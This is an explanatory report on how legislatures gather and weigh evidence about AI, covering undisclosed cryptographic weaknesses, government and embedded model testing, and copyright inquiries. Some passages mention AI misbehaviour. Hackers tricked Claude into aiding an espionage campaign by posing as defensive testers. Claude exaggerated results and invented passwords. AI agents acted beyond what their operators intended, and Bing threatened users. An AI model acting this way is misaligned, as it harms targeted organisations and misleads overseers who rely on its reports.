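Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, ought to be a good subject for outside checks, because an attack on it either works or doesn't. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) named the algorithms the company had attacked, which were HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to check. It ran in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES attack only made a theoretical search faster. A computer can check a proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the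 right claim.

Outsiders could not check the findings that became public in December. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose.

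The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own. On 2 December it announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

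The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, but he would not name the algorithms. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

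A legislator following the news that week could easily have confused the undisclosed weaknesses with a theoretical attack on post-quantum methods that Anthropic had published on 30 November. Independent cryptographers considered that attack impractical, and the companies stressed that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated to it and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged.

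| Question | Public answer | Who has given it |
|---|---|---|
| Are the weaknesses real? | Yes | Both companies and the British agency |
| Do they affect cryptography in use? | Yes, some of it | Both companies, the NSA and the British agency |
| Is there an immediate threat to the public? | No | Both companies and the British agency; US agencies said no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Which algorithms, and how badly? | None | Nobody |
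| Did US officials ask companies to pause the research? | Disputed territory: reported, unconfirmed | Axios says yes; the NSA has not said |

The agreement on the first three answers is reassuring, but the sources are not fully independent. The US government learned of the weaknesses from the companies, and the British agency learned of them from the US government. Martin does not report whether British mathematicians repeated the work or relied on the American assessment. Still, both agencies employ people who can check a mathematical result, and neither profits from selling AI. The companies' separate discoveries add some support, although it is unclear from their statement whether they found the same weaknesses.

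The danger depends most on how badly the cryptographic algorithms are damaged. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the US government has explained whether the findings only weaken mathematical assumptions or break a standard completely. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. He names no sources for either claim. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reports that two days later the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request.

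How much the secrecy matters depends on the decision. A legislator voting on money to replace old cryptography in hospitals or tax offices already knows enough, because the remedy is the same whichever algorithm is weak. The companies have also moved their own switching deadline to the first half of 2027, which is more convincing than a statement because it takes effort.

A legislator considering limits on AI research into cryptography knows much less. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that American restraint would not stop laboratories elsewhere. These arguments are plausible, but they come from the companies whose research would be restricted. To weigh them, she would want to know how much human skill the discoveries took and how soon a foreign laboratory could repeat them. The companies are withholding the methods and dates she would need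 to judge this, with good reason, since attackers could use them too. Members with security clearance could ask for a classified briefing, but they could not then fully explain their reasons in public.

A subcommittee of the House of Representatives scheduled a hearing on AI and encryption for 10 December. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When* lists three witnesses from cybersecurity companies and an industry coalition, and one from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. They are well placed to discuss how prepared the country is for a major incident, but none represents Anthropic, OpenAI or the NSA, so members could not expect a first-hand account of the weaknesses.

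### The espionage report of November 2025

Anthropic was also the main source for a major security claim a year earlier. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it described an operation it had detected in September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers tricked Claude into helping by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six critical points in each attack.

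The report quickly reached legislators. Senator Chris Murphy called for AI regulation to become a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Murphy was being played by people who wanted regulatory capture and the end of open models. Meta had released many such models, so it had an interest as well. Later that month Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify.

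Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to verify its claims of cyberattacks automated with Claude. Reports on cyberattacks usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Other organisations can search their own networks for these traces, and researchers can compare them with those of known groups. Anthropic published no such indicators, and it did not answer when BleepingComputer asked for technical details. The site's article, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025), quotes critics including Kevin Beaumont, a well-known security researcher.

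Anthropic said in the report that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could check parts of the account. The day after publication, it corrected its statement that the AI made thousands of requests per second to say that it made thousands in total, often several per second. In December 2025 Anthropic sent Logan Graham, later its witness in New York, to the House hearing, where members could question him about the campaign. His testimony was no substitute for evidence that other specialists could examine.

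The claim that the attack happened is fairly credible, since Anthropic admitted that criminals had misused its product and that its safeguards had failed to stop them. The figure of 80 to 90 percent for Claude's share of the work deserves more caution because it depends on what one counts as work, and choosing 30 targets may matter more than scanning thousands of computers. Anthropic also conceded that Claude had often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented passwords, which the hackers then had to check. Anthropic sells AI to defenders, so it had an interest in its wider conclusion that they need AI too.

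### Government testers

Government institutes can test models and have no product to sell. The UK set up its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can run some national security tests, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would work may require secrets that no company should have.

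Parliament gets some of AISI's results through ministers. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The most recent models had substantially exceeded that trend. Testers usually measure length by the time a skilled person would need. At the stated rate, a model limited to ten-minute tasks would have successors that could manage, 18 months later, tasks of

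10 × 2^(18/5) ≈ 121 minutes

or about two hours. This is better evidence than a single company's score because one tester measured models from different developers over time. But the trend does not tell MPs how many real attacks to expect, because attackers also have to get past people defending their networks.

Narayan also told the Commons that AI agents had acted beyond what their operators intended in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI. Three days earlier, the chair of the Commons science committee had asked him how confident the government was that developers' tests before release were robust enough. AISI's test results cannot show whether those tests are robust enough, because a model can score well on hacking tasks whether or not its developer has tested it properly.

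MPs have had trouble getting evidence from AISI directly. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had left a request for a meeting in July unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when Parliament would be in recess. De Zoete did give evidence in public on 13 October. In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to models before release, or that any action will follow when its assessment differs from a company's.

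In the United States, officials have kept the testing arrangements from public view. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose information about the framework. VandeHei reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

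Most members of Congress therefore cannot judge whether the tests are too weak or too strict. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Without the test results and the standard officials applied, a legislator cannot tell whether the models had become safer in the meantime.

### Assessors inside the companies

Another partial remedy is to let outside assessors work inside a company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access like that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within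 an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded assessors can see how a company chose its tests and what it left out of the system card, neither of which a legislator could learn by testing the released model. Unlike a bank, which cannot turn its examiners away, an AI company that has let assessors in voluntarily could decline to renew the arrangement, so assessors who want to stay may hesitate to embarrass the company. At OpenAI, assessors work within an agreed scope, so they may not mention a subject only because the agreement did not cover it.

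Redaction creates a similar uncertainty, as Byrne found when Anthropic declined to give him METR's full report. If a committee can't read the redacted passages, it can ask METR whether those passages would change a reader's view of its conclusions. It should also treat METR's findings at Anthropic and OpenAI as coming from one organisation, because a gap in METR's methods could affect both.

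## How committees in the UK, the EU and the US gather and weigh evidence

Committees determine which evidence a legislature hears, how closely its members examine it and whether the government has to reply. Between July 2025 and March 2026, committees in Washington, London and Brussels all considered whether companies may train AI on copyrighted works without permission. Many of the same studies and arguments were available to all of them, so procedure explains much of the difference in what they cited.

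The committees started from different copyright laws. UK law requires a licence for most commercial AI training done in the country. A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out. In the United States, judges decide case by case whether an unlicensed use is "fair use", which needs no permission.

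### Who frames the question and picks the witnesses

A British select committee chooses its own subjects within a broad remit. Its members come from several parties and agree on a single list of witnesses, which the committee's staff usually draft. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) reports on a deliberately short inquiry. The committee held seven sessions with 21 witnesses and received 29 written submissions after a targeted call for evidence.

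Six of the 21 witnesses spoke for creators, publishers or copyright owners, and four for Google, start-ups and technology trade associations. The others were four ministers and officials, three academics, three people from smaller or more specialised technology companies, and the head of Fairly Trained, which certifies AI companies that license their training data. Google was the only developer of leading models to answer questions in person. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft sent only written evidence.

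The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an AI inquiry in October 2026 and will keep it open as it finishes separate pieces of work. It will issue small calls for evidence on particular questions rather than one large call at the start. It also plans to track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions. This suits a subject that changes as quickly as AI. But a teacher or translator with useful evidence may never hear of a short call on a narrow subject, whereas companies employ people to watch for such calls.

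In the European Parliament, a single member, the rapporteur, drafts a committee's report. The political groups bid for reports with points, and the groups that miss out name "shadow" rapporteurs to negotiate changes. The legal affairs committee gave the copyright report to Axel Voss, who had also steered the 2019 directive through Parliament. He knew the law unusually well, but he was also assessing rules he had helped to write. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) consists of the 370 amendments other members proposed to his draft. Amendments could change almost anything Voss recommended, but not whom he had met while writing the draft.

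In the US Congress, a committee's chair chooses the subject of a hearing and most of the witnesses. The minority party has a right to call its own witnesses and usually gets one or two seats on a panel. The chair can assemble a friendly panel, as Leach argued about the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, or a hostile one. Josh Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing entitled "Too Big to Prosecute?" on 16 July 2025 about the use of copyrighted works for AI training, and heard from bereaved parents two months later.

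Nobody from an AI company testified, and four of the five witnesses criticised the companies. The novelist David Baldacci was suing OpenAI, and Maxwell Pritt was a lawyer for authors suing Meta. The other two critics, Michael Smith and Bhamati Viswanathan, were academics. Edward Lee, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the companies' fair use defence and wanted to leave the question to the courts.

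### What members and witnesses must declare

The Lords committee prints its members' relevant interests at the back of its report, so readers can take them into account. Lord Tarassenko advised a medical AI company. Baroness Owen attended a Google event in December 2024, and Google paid for her travel and accommodation. Baroness Wheatcroft, who left the committee in January 2026, chaired a complaints committee at the Financial Times, and newspapers are among the copyright owners who want payment.

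The list of witnesses is less informative, because it gives only names, employers and job titles. Readers can tell from these whose interests a trade association employee represents, but not whether a company has funded a professor's research.

The US House of Representatives has a stricter rule, called Truth in Testimony. Witnesses from outside government must submit a CV and disclose any federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments from the previous three years that relate to the hearing. They must also say whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject. But they don't have to disclose shares they own or research money from private companies, which are the more likely conflicts in a hearing on AI.

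The House rule did not apply to the July 2025 hearing, which was in the Senate, and the Senate has no such rule for all its committees. Smith co-directs a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has received gifts from the film studios' trade association. The gifts don't make his research wrong, and his academic papers disclose them. Even the House rule would not have required him to mention them, because the money is private.

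The European Parliament requires rapporteurs to list the lobbyists whose input they used. Voss's list, at the end of the *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), has well over 100 names, including Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney, Universal Music, several authors' groups, the Premier League and an association of shipowners. Many names appear more than once. One entry is just "Lawyer" and another just "Vorsitzender" (German for "chairman").

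The list is good evidence that Voss heard from both sides, but it does not record what anyone asked for or which passages changed as a result. In the UK, a reader can look up what Google told the Lords committee and compare it with the report, but a reader of Voss's report would have to ask Google's European counterparts, or Voss himself, what they discussed.

### Who advises the members

A clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer staffed the Lords inquiry. British committees can also hire specialist advisers and use the two Houses' libraries and the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). POST has written short briefings for both Houses since 1989. Its staff interview researchers, companies and officials, and outside specialists review the drafts. The briefings do not recommend a policy. The Lords committee cited POST's glossary for a definition of computing power,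 but on the copyright dispute it relied mainly on what witnesses told it and on documents that it or they had found.

Members of the European Parliament have more research help. The European Parliamentary Research Service writes briefings and checks the Commission's impact assessments, including the one for the AI Act. Separate policy departments commission studies from outside experts at a committee's request. The legal affairs committee, for example, requested one on AI and copyright.

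That request led to *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), by Nicola Lucchi, a professor of comparative law in Barcelona. Lucchi concluded that the 2019 exception was not designed for generative AI and that works made entirely by machines should have no copyright. Lucchi also called a statutory payment scheme for creators essential, said responsibility was divided among too many institutions, and warned of legal uncertainty and cultural decline without reform.

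The study is a legal scholar's analysis, and it is stronger on legal questions, such as whether training fits the wording of the exception, than on economic ones. The executive summary describes three scenarios for 2030: a good one in which the EU introduces payment and transparency rules and the creative economy thrives, a middling one with partial reform, and a bad one in which the EU does nothing. No scenario has strict rules driving developers away or leaving Europeans with worse AI. A reader who treats the scenarios as forecasts will conclude that more regulation always helps, but this is an assumption built into them.

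Congress has the largest research staff of the three. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) works only for Congress and explains the arguments on each side without recommending a policy. Since 2018, it has published most of its reports, including one on generative AI and copyright, updated several times. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines how federal agencies spend money and run programmes. It also assesses new technologies, including generative AI, and unlike CRS makes recommendations.

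From 1972 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff spent a year or more on detailed studies of a single technology. Its board had equal numbers of legislators from the two parties, drawn from both the Senate and the House, so neither party could control what it studied. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting budgets. Critics had complained that its studies often arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. GAO has since taken over some of the work, but no American body now has a bipartisan board of legislators that chooses studies of new technology.

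Congress also gets advice on copyright from the US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress. The office began asking for comments on AI in August 2023, received more than 10,000, and released its analysis of AI training in a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025. It concluded that only some training would count as fair use. Commercial training that produces works competing with the originals was among the least likely to qualify, particularly if the developer had obtained the originals illegally. The office saw no need yet for the government to intervene in the licensing market.

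President Trump dismissed the head of the Copyright Office the next day. Some Democrats blamed the report because of the timing, but they could not prove that it was the reason. Even so, officials who write the next report may be less willing to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### What the Lords accepted and what they discounted

Meta told the Lords committee that the UK would receive $6.4 billion of AI investment in 2025 if it allowed commercial text and data mining, compared with $1.9 billion to $3.2 billion if it did not. The estimate came from a consultancy, Europe Economics, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade association to which Meta belongs. Their analysis included a survey in which 66 percent of respondents from the British AI sector said they would take projects abroad if other countries protected data mining and the UK did not.

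The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee discounted the $6.4 billion figure because it measured only investment in data mining and left out any harm to the creative industries. This is a good reason not to treat the figure as the net benefit of an exception, but it does not show that the investment estimate is wrong. A stronger objection is that the survey asked respondents to predict their own behaviour under a rule they would gain from, so they had little reason to admit that they would stay without it.

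The committee had better evidence that copyright is not the main obstacle to British AI. In its earlier inquiry into growing technology companies, firms had complained more about finance, computing power and talent. A government study of the AI sector had similar results. Neither was part of a campaign about copyright, so participants had less reason to exaggerate its importance. When the committee asked Antony Walker of the trade association techUK to compare copyright with energy prices and access to capital, he called it "of pretty equal relevance".

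Members also checked some claims against the companies' own products. Google's witness argued that AI systems are meant to produce new content, not look up existing works. The committee pointed out that several Google products search for current web pages, summarise them and link to them. This countered the general claim that AI only creates new content, but it did not settle whether training a model needs a licence.

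The committee scrutinised figures from the creative industries less closely. It repeated CISAC's forecast of a €22 billion loss to creators and noted that CISAC had commissioned the study. But it did not add a warning like the one it gave about the CCIA's estimate, although CISAC's figure is also one-sided and leaves out what creators and their customers might gain from AI. The committee also cited surveys by creators' organisations, including one in which 86 percent of authors reported lower earnings because of AI, without discussing who had replied.

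Another figure came from Deezer, a music streaming service, which said in January 2026 that people were uploading 60,000 entirely AI-generated tracks a day, or 39 percent of all new tracks. Deezer counted these tracks directly from its own data, but it said in the same announcement that it planned to sell the detection tool it had used. The count also covers uploads rather than plays, so if hardly anyone plays most of these tracks, they take much less than 39 percent of listeners' attention and of musicians' income.

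In its conclusions, the committee compared the AI sector's contribution to the economy, about £12 billion in 2024, with the creative industries' £124 billion in 2023. Like the campaigners' total, the creative industries' figure includes software, which the government's later figures for 2024 put at £62 billion out of £146 billion. Without it, the creative industries contributed

146 − 62 = 84

or £84 billion, which is seven times the AI sector's contribution instead of ten. The order is the same, but neither sector's size shows how much it would gain or lose from a change in the law. The comparison also leaves out every other business that uses AI, although the committee had noted earlier in its report that the government expected the largest gains to come from them.

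The committee's caution about an exception is still defensible. It is fair to ask people proposing a change to an existing law to show that it would help, and the case for an exception rested largely on interested parties' forecasts. But 12 days before the government published its impact assessment, the committee urged ministers to rule out one of the options, even though it called the assessment "an essential basis" for any decision on changing the law.

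### What the British government admitted about its evidence

After the dispute over the copyright consultation, Parliament required the UK government by law to produce an impact assessment, which is an official estimate of the costs and benefits of policy options. In its assessment of March 2026, the government put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of the four options and did not choose between them. It admitted "significant gaps in evidence" and promised more research.

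It also explained why the effects were hard to predict. If developers can keep training models in permissive countries, a change in British law will have little effect on how much they pay for British books and music. If foreign courts or better technical barriers force developers to buy licences, a British copyright exception could cost creators much more. The government assessed each option under both scenarios, and the results often differed between them.

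Some of its large numbers tell legislators nothing about copyright. The assessment says that the AI sector could contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. This range takes the sector's £12 billion in 2024 and assumes growth of 10 to 40 percent a year, in line with earlier technologies such as electricity or computing:

12 × 1.10⁶ ≈ 21

12 × 1.40⁶ ≈ 90

Nothing in the calculation changes with the copyright rules, so nobody can use the range to show what an exception would be worth.

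The evidence on businesses that use AI is more informative. In official survey data, about 1 percent of businesses said that legal risks related to copyright were preventing or delaying their use of AI. Research that Microsoft commissioned from the consultancy Public First found that 39 percent of firms already doing text and data mining called legal risk a barrier to further adoption. The two results look far apart, but only 19 percent of the firms in Public First's survey did any data mining. As a share of all firms, its result is

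0.39 × 0.19 ≈ 0.07

or 7 percent, and that covers legal risks of every kind, including privacy. The remaining gap is therefore not surprising.

The government was more open than the Lords committee about who had paid for research. It cited a finding that 83 percent of respondents expected transparency rules to delay AI products in the UK, but noted that the research was by the CCIA, whose members largely supported a copyright exception. It also pointed out that a link between flexible copyright laws and AI investment did not prove that the laws caused the investment.

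The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent body, reviews many British impact assessments. It reviewed the government's earlier summary of the options in 2024, but the law did not require it to review the 2026 assessment. If ministers propose a bill, they will have to produce a full assessment, which the committee may then review.

### What the European Parliament cited

Voss's committee approved his report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with two abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, called the outcome incoherent in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) and noted that nobody had tabled further amendments after the committee's vote. The report is an "own-initiative" report, meaning Parliament gave its opinion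 without a proposal from the Commission, and it has no legal force.

The European Parliament's text is a resolution, which lists laws and documents, then makes a series of statements beginning with "whereas", then sets out its requests. The documents listed include Lucchi's study and a 2025 study by the EU's intellectual property office, but the resolution does not link them to particular statements. One "whereas" refers to "evidence of the widespread violation of copyright rules" by AI providers, including the use of pirated sources, without giving a reference. Such evidence existed in the records of American lawsuits, and a footnote would have let readers judge how widespread the practice was.

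The lack of references also lets errors through. The resolution puts the creative and cultural sector at about 4 percent of the EU's value added and 6.9 percent of its gross domestic product. Value added is roughly nine-tenths of GDP in the EU, so 4 percent of value added is about 3.6 percent of GDP. The two percentages must come from studies that defined the sector differently, and a legislator who quotes the larger one should find out which industries it includes.

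Parliament agreed with Lucchi's study that works made entirely by AI should have no copyright. But Lucchi considered a payment scheme set by law essential, while the resolution emphasises voluntary licences and leaves copyright owners free to set the price. Parliament may have had good reasons, since a scheme set by law can limit an owner's power to refuse. The resolution does not explain the choice, so a reader cannot tell whether members weighed the study's argument or preferred what copyright owners had asked for.

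The most striking number is in the explanatory statement, which the rapporteur writes and Parliament does not vote on. Voss suggested that, until a better solution existed, AI companies should pay a flat fee of 5 to 7 percent of their global turnover. He gave no calculation. Read literally, a company with a turnover of €300 billion would owe

0.05 × 300 = 15

0.07 × 300 = 21

or €15 billion to €21 billion a year, even if it earned most of its money from advertising. The upper figure is almost as much as CISAC's estimate of creators' losses over five years. The resolution that Parliament adopted asks for payment for past uses but opposes giving companies a general licence in return for a flat payment. Anyone who cites the 5 to 7 percent as the Parliament's position is therefore mistaken.

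### Impact assessments in Brussels

The European Commission usually has to publish an impact assessment with any proposal likely to have significant effects. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the draft first and can send it back. The Board gave the first draft of the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020. The Commission revised the draft substantially and received a positive opinion in March 2021, a month before it proposed the law.

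The Board still had reservations, including that the Commission had not properly explained its cost calculations or why they differed from those in the study by Renda and colleagues. A full explanation would have made it harder to spread the inflated €31 billion figure a few months later. The 2021 assessment also became outdated quickly. Parliament and the Council added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the assessment could not have included the cost of those duties.

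The Digital Omnibus, proposed on 19 November 2025, received less scrutiny. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment, so the Board had no draft to review. The Commission relied on a staff working document, meetings with companies and other interested groups, and consultations, including a call for evidence that closed five weeks before the proposal. It expected the wider digital package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

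The Commission argued that the changes were targeted and technical. That argument is reasonable for simplifying a form, but delaying safeguards on hiring software or medical devices also affects job applicants and patients. An estimate of business savings does not measure what those people lose. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several other urgent proposals without proper assessments. Her inquiry did not cover the digital package, but she criticised the same kind of shortcut.

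### What the Senate heard, and what the parties cite

The strongest evidence at the July 2025 hearing was a set of internal Meta messages about employees downloading pirated books to train AI. Pritt described the messages, which had come out in a lawsuit against the company. They were written at the time, and Meta's lawyers had been able to contest them in court. Senators could rely on them as evidence of what the company did, but Pritt, the opposing side's lawyer, had chosen which ones to present.

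They were much weaker evidence that Congress should change the law. In June 2025 a federal judge had ruled in Meta's favour on fair use in the same case, partly because the authors had not shown that the training harmed sales of their books. He added that other authors with better evidence might win. An economist could have told the senators how to measure such harm. Smith spoke about the harm from piracy, but the panel had no developer who could say what licences would cost. On 21 July, five days after the hearing, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would let people sue companies that trained AI on their works without consent.

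The Lords committee used American evidence selectively too. It quoted the Copyright Office's finding that the comparison between AI training and human learning "rests on a faulty premise", but did not mention in that passage that the office also expected some training to be fair use.

Hawley and Blumenthal could agree on copyright, which divides industries more than parties. On most subjects, the two American parties draw on different research. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, Science, 2025) matched scientific papers with citations in tens of thousands of reports by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with either side. Only about 5 percent of these papers were cited by both sides.

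A low overlap does not by itself prove bias, because there are so many papers to choose from. Suppose that each party picks 100 papers at random from 1,000 good ones on a subject. On average they will share

100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10

papers out of 190 different ones, which is also about 5 percent. The researchers' other results are better evidence of a partisan difference. Committee reports were nearly twice as likely to cite science when Democrats controlled the committee, and reports by left-leaning think tanks were about five times as likely to do so as those by right-leaning ones.

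A member of Congress who reads only her own side's reports will miss nearly all the research that the other side cites. In Britain, committee members from different parties have to agree on one report or publicly vote against parts of it, so they at least read the same references. They can still share a bias, as the Lords committee's gentler treatment of the creative industries' figures suggests.

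### Who has to answer

The British government conventionally replies to a select committee's report within about two months. Its reply to the Lords committee took ten weeks and came out on 15 May 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*, the government answered each recommendation. It repeated that it had no preferred option. The committee had asked it to rule out an exception for text and data mining, but it did not do so. It also confirmed that developers need licences unless an existing exception applies, and announced a consultation on digital replicas, meaning AI copies of a person's face or voice.

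According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), the government agreed with many of the committee's concerns but preferred a slower approach to legislation. Ministers must reply to the committee but need not accept its recommendations, and their reply puts their reasons on record. In the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026), Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, could therefore point to a specific gap, arguing that voluntary best practice would not make developers disclose their training data. The technology industry body techUK (2026) disagreed with the committee's recommendations.

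The Commission also answers Parliament's own-initiative resolutions in writing. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) groups its answers by subject and lists 16 of the resolution's 28 substantive paragraphs as the ones it answers. Some of the others contain no request, but paragraph 16 contains the most far-reaching one in the resolution. Parliament wanted EU copyright law to apply to every model sold in Europe, wherever it was trained, and wanted models that broke that law kept off the market. The Commission's reply does not list that paragraph or discuss a ban.

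The Commission is also vague about a request it does list. Parliament wanted courts to presume that a developer had used a protected work if the developer failed to disclose its training data. The Commission promised to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms". It pointed to its review of the 2019 directive, a study of a register for opt-outs and a case before the EU's Court of Justice that may settle how the exception applies to AI. These are sensible reasons to wait, and the next evidence will come from them.

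Nobody has to issue a response to a US congressional hearing. Committees often publish only a transcript, with no report, and the chair may draw any conclusion from it. Congress has less need of a response because it can write and pass the law itself. Federal agencies must, however, tell Congress what they have done about GAO's recommendations. When a committee approves a bill, the Congressional Budget Office estimates its effect on the federal budget and on those it would regulate. This estimate is much narrower than a European impact assessment and would not cover, for example, whether a right to sue AI companies would leave novelists better off.

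### The three systems side by side

| | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the question | A cross-party committee | The rapporteur, then members through amendments | The committee's chair |
| Who picks the witnesses | The committee, from one agreed list | Groups agree on hearings; the rapporteur chooses private meetings | The chair picks most, the minority party a few |
| Interests on record | Members' interests, printed in Lords reports | Lobbyists whose input the rapporteur used | In the House, witnesses' government money and posts with interested bodies |
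| Who advises members | POST, the libraries, specialist advisers | The research service, commissioned experts | CRS, GAO, the Copyright Office |
| References in the report | Detailed footnotes by custom | A list of documents, few references for facts | Often no report after a hearing |
| Who checks the official assessment | Regulatory Policy Committee, in some cases | Regulatory Scrutiny Board, if there is an assessment | Congressional Budget Office makes a narrower estimate |
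| Who must answer | The government, in about two months | The Commission, in writing | Nobody, except agencies on GAO's advice |
| Copyright: main evidence | 21 witnesses and 29 submissions | Lucchi's study and an EU agency's study | Court documents and five witnesses |
| Copyright: discounted | The CCIA's investment estimate | Lucchi's case for payment set by law, without explanation | The case for leaving fair use to the courts, in Hawley's bill |
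| Copyright: missing | Reliable estimates of either side's gains and losses | References for claims of infringement, any basis for the fee | AI developers, the cost of licences |

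## How much evidence to require before making a law

A committee can weigh its evidence well and still not know whether it has enough to justify a law. AI makes this harder because it changes faster than researchers can study it. Legislators who act early may pass an ineffective or harmful rule, but if they wait, the damage may happen first. The International Scientific Report on AI calls this the "evidence dilemma".

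### The positions in the dispute

The dispute developed around SB 1047, the Californian bill on safety measures for the largest AI models. Pho recalls that eight Californian members of the US Congress opposed it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. On 24 September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They asked for a high standard of evidence before legislators adopt "highly committal policy", because they feared that major laws written without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

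The researchers did not define "highly committal". A ban on training certain models would surely qualify, but a duty to publish test results probably would not, since they favoured transparency requirements for advanced models and thought a registry of such models might help. They also proposed a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a model gaining a specific dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a model will gain that ability could still agree in advance on how to respond if it does.

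Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposed a stricter condition. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argued that the United States should depart from its existing rules only once it understands AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Casado pointed to false alarms, including the claim that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release and the fear that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election. According to Fortune (2024), he acknowledged his bias as a venture capitalist and hoped that academics would inform policymakers in future.

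Bommasani has since put more weight on how policy can create evidence. In the interview for Stanford HAI, he said his team wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that a shortage of good studies does not stop legislators from acting.

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but they argue that the existing evidence is biased and that requiring a lot of it before making a law therefore hides some risks. Companies choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, so they catch a model's openly hostile remarks about a group more readily than its subtle biases. And there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

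Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. If each launch had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of nine successes in a row would be

0.96⁹ ≈ 0.69

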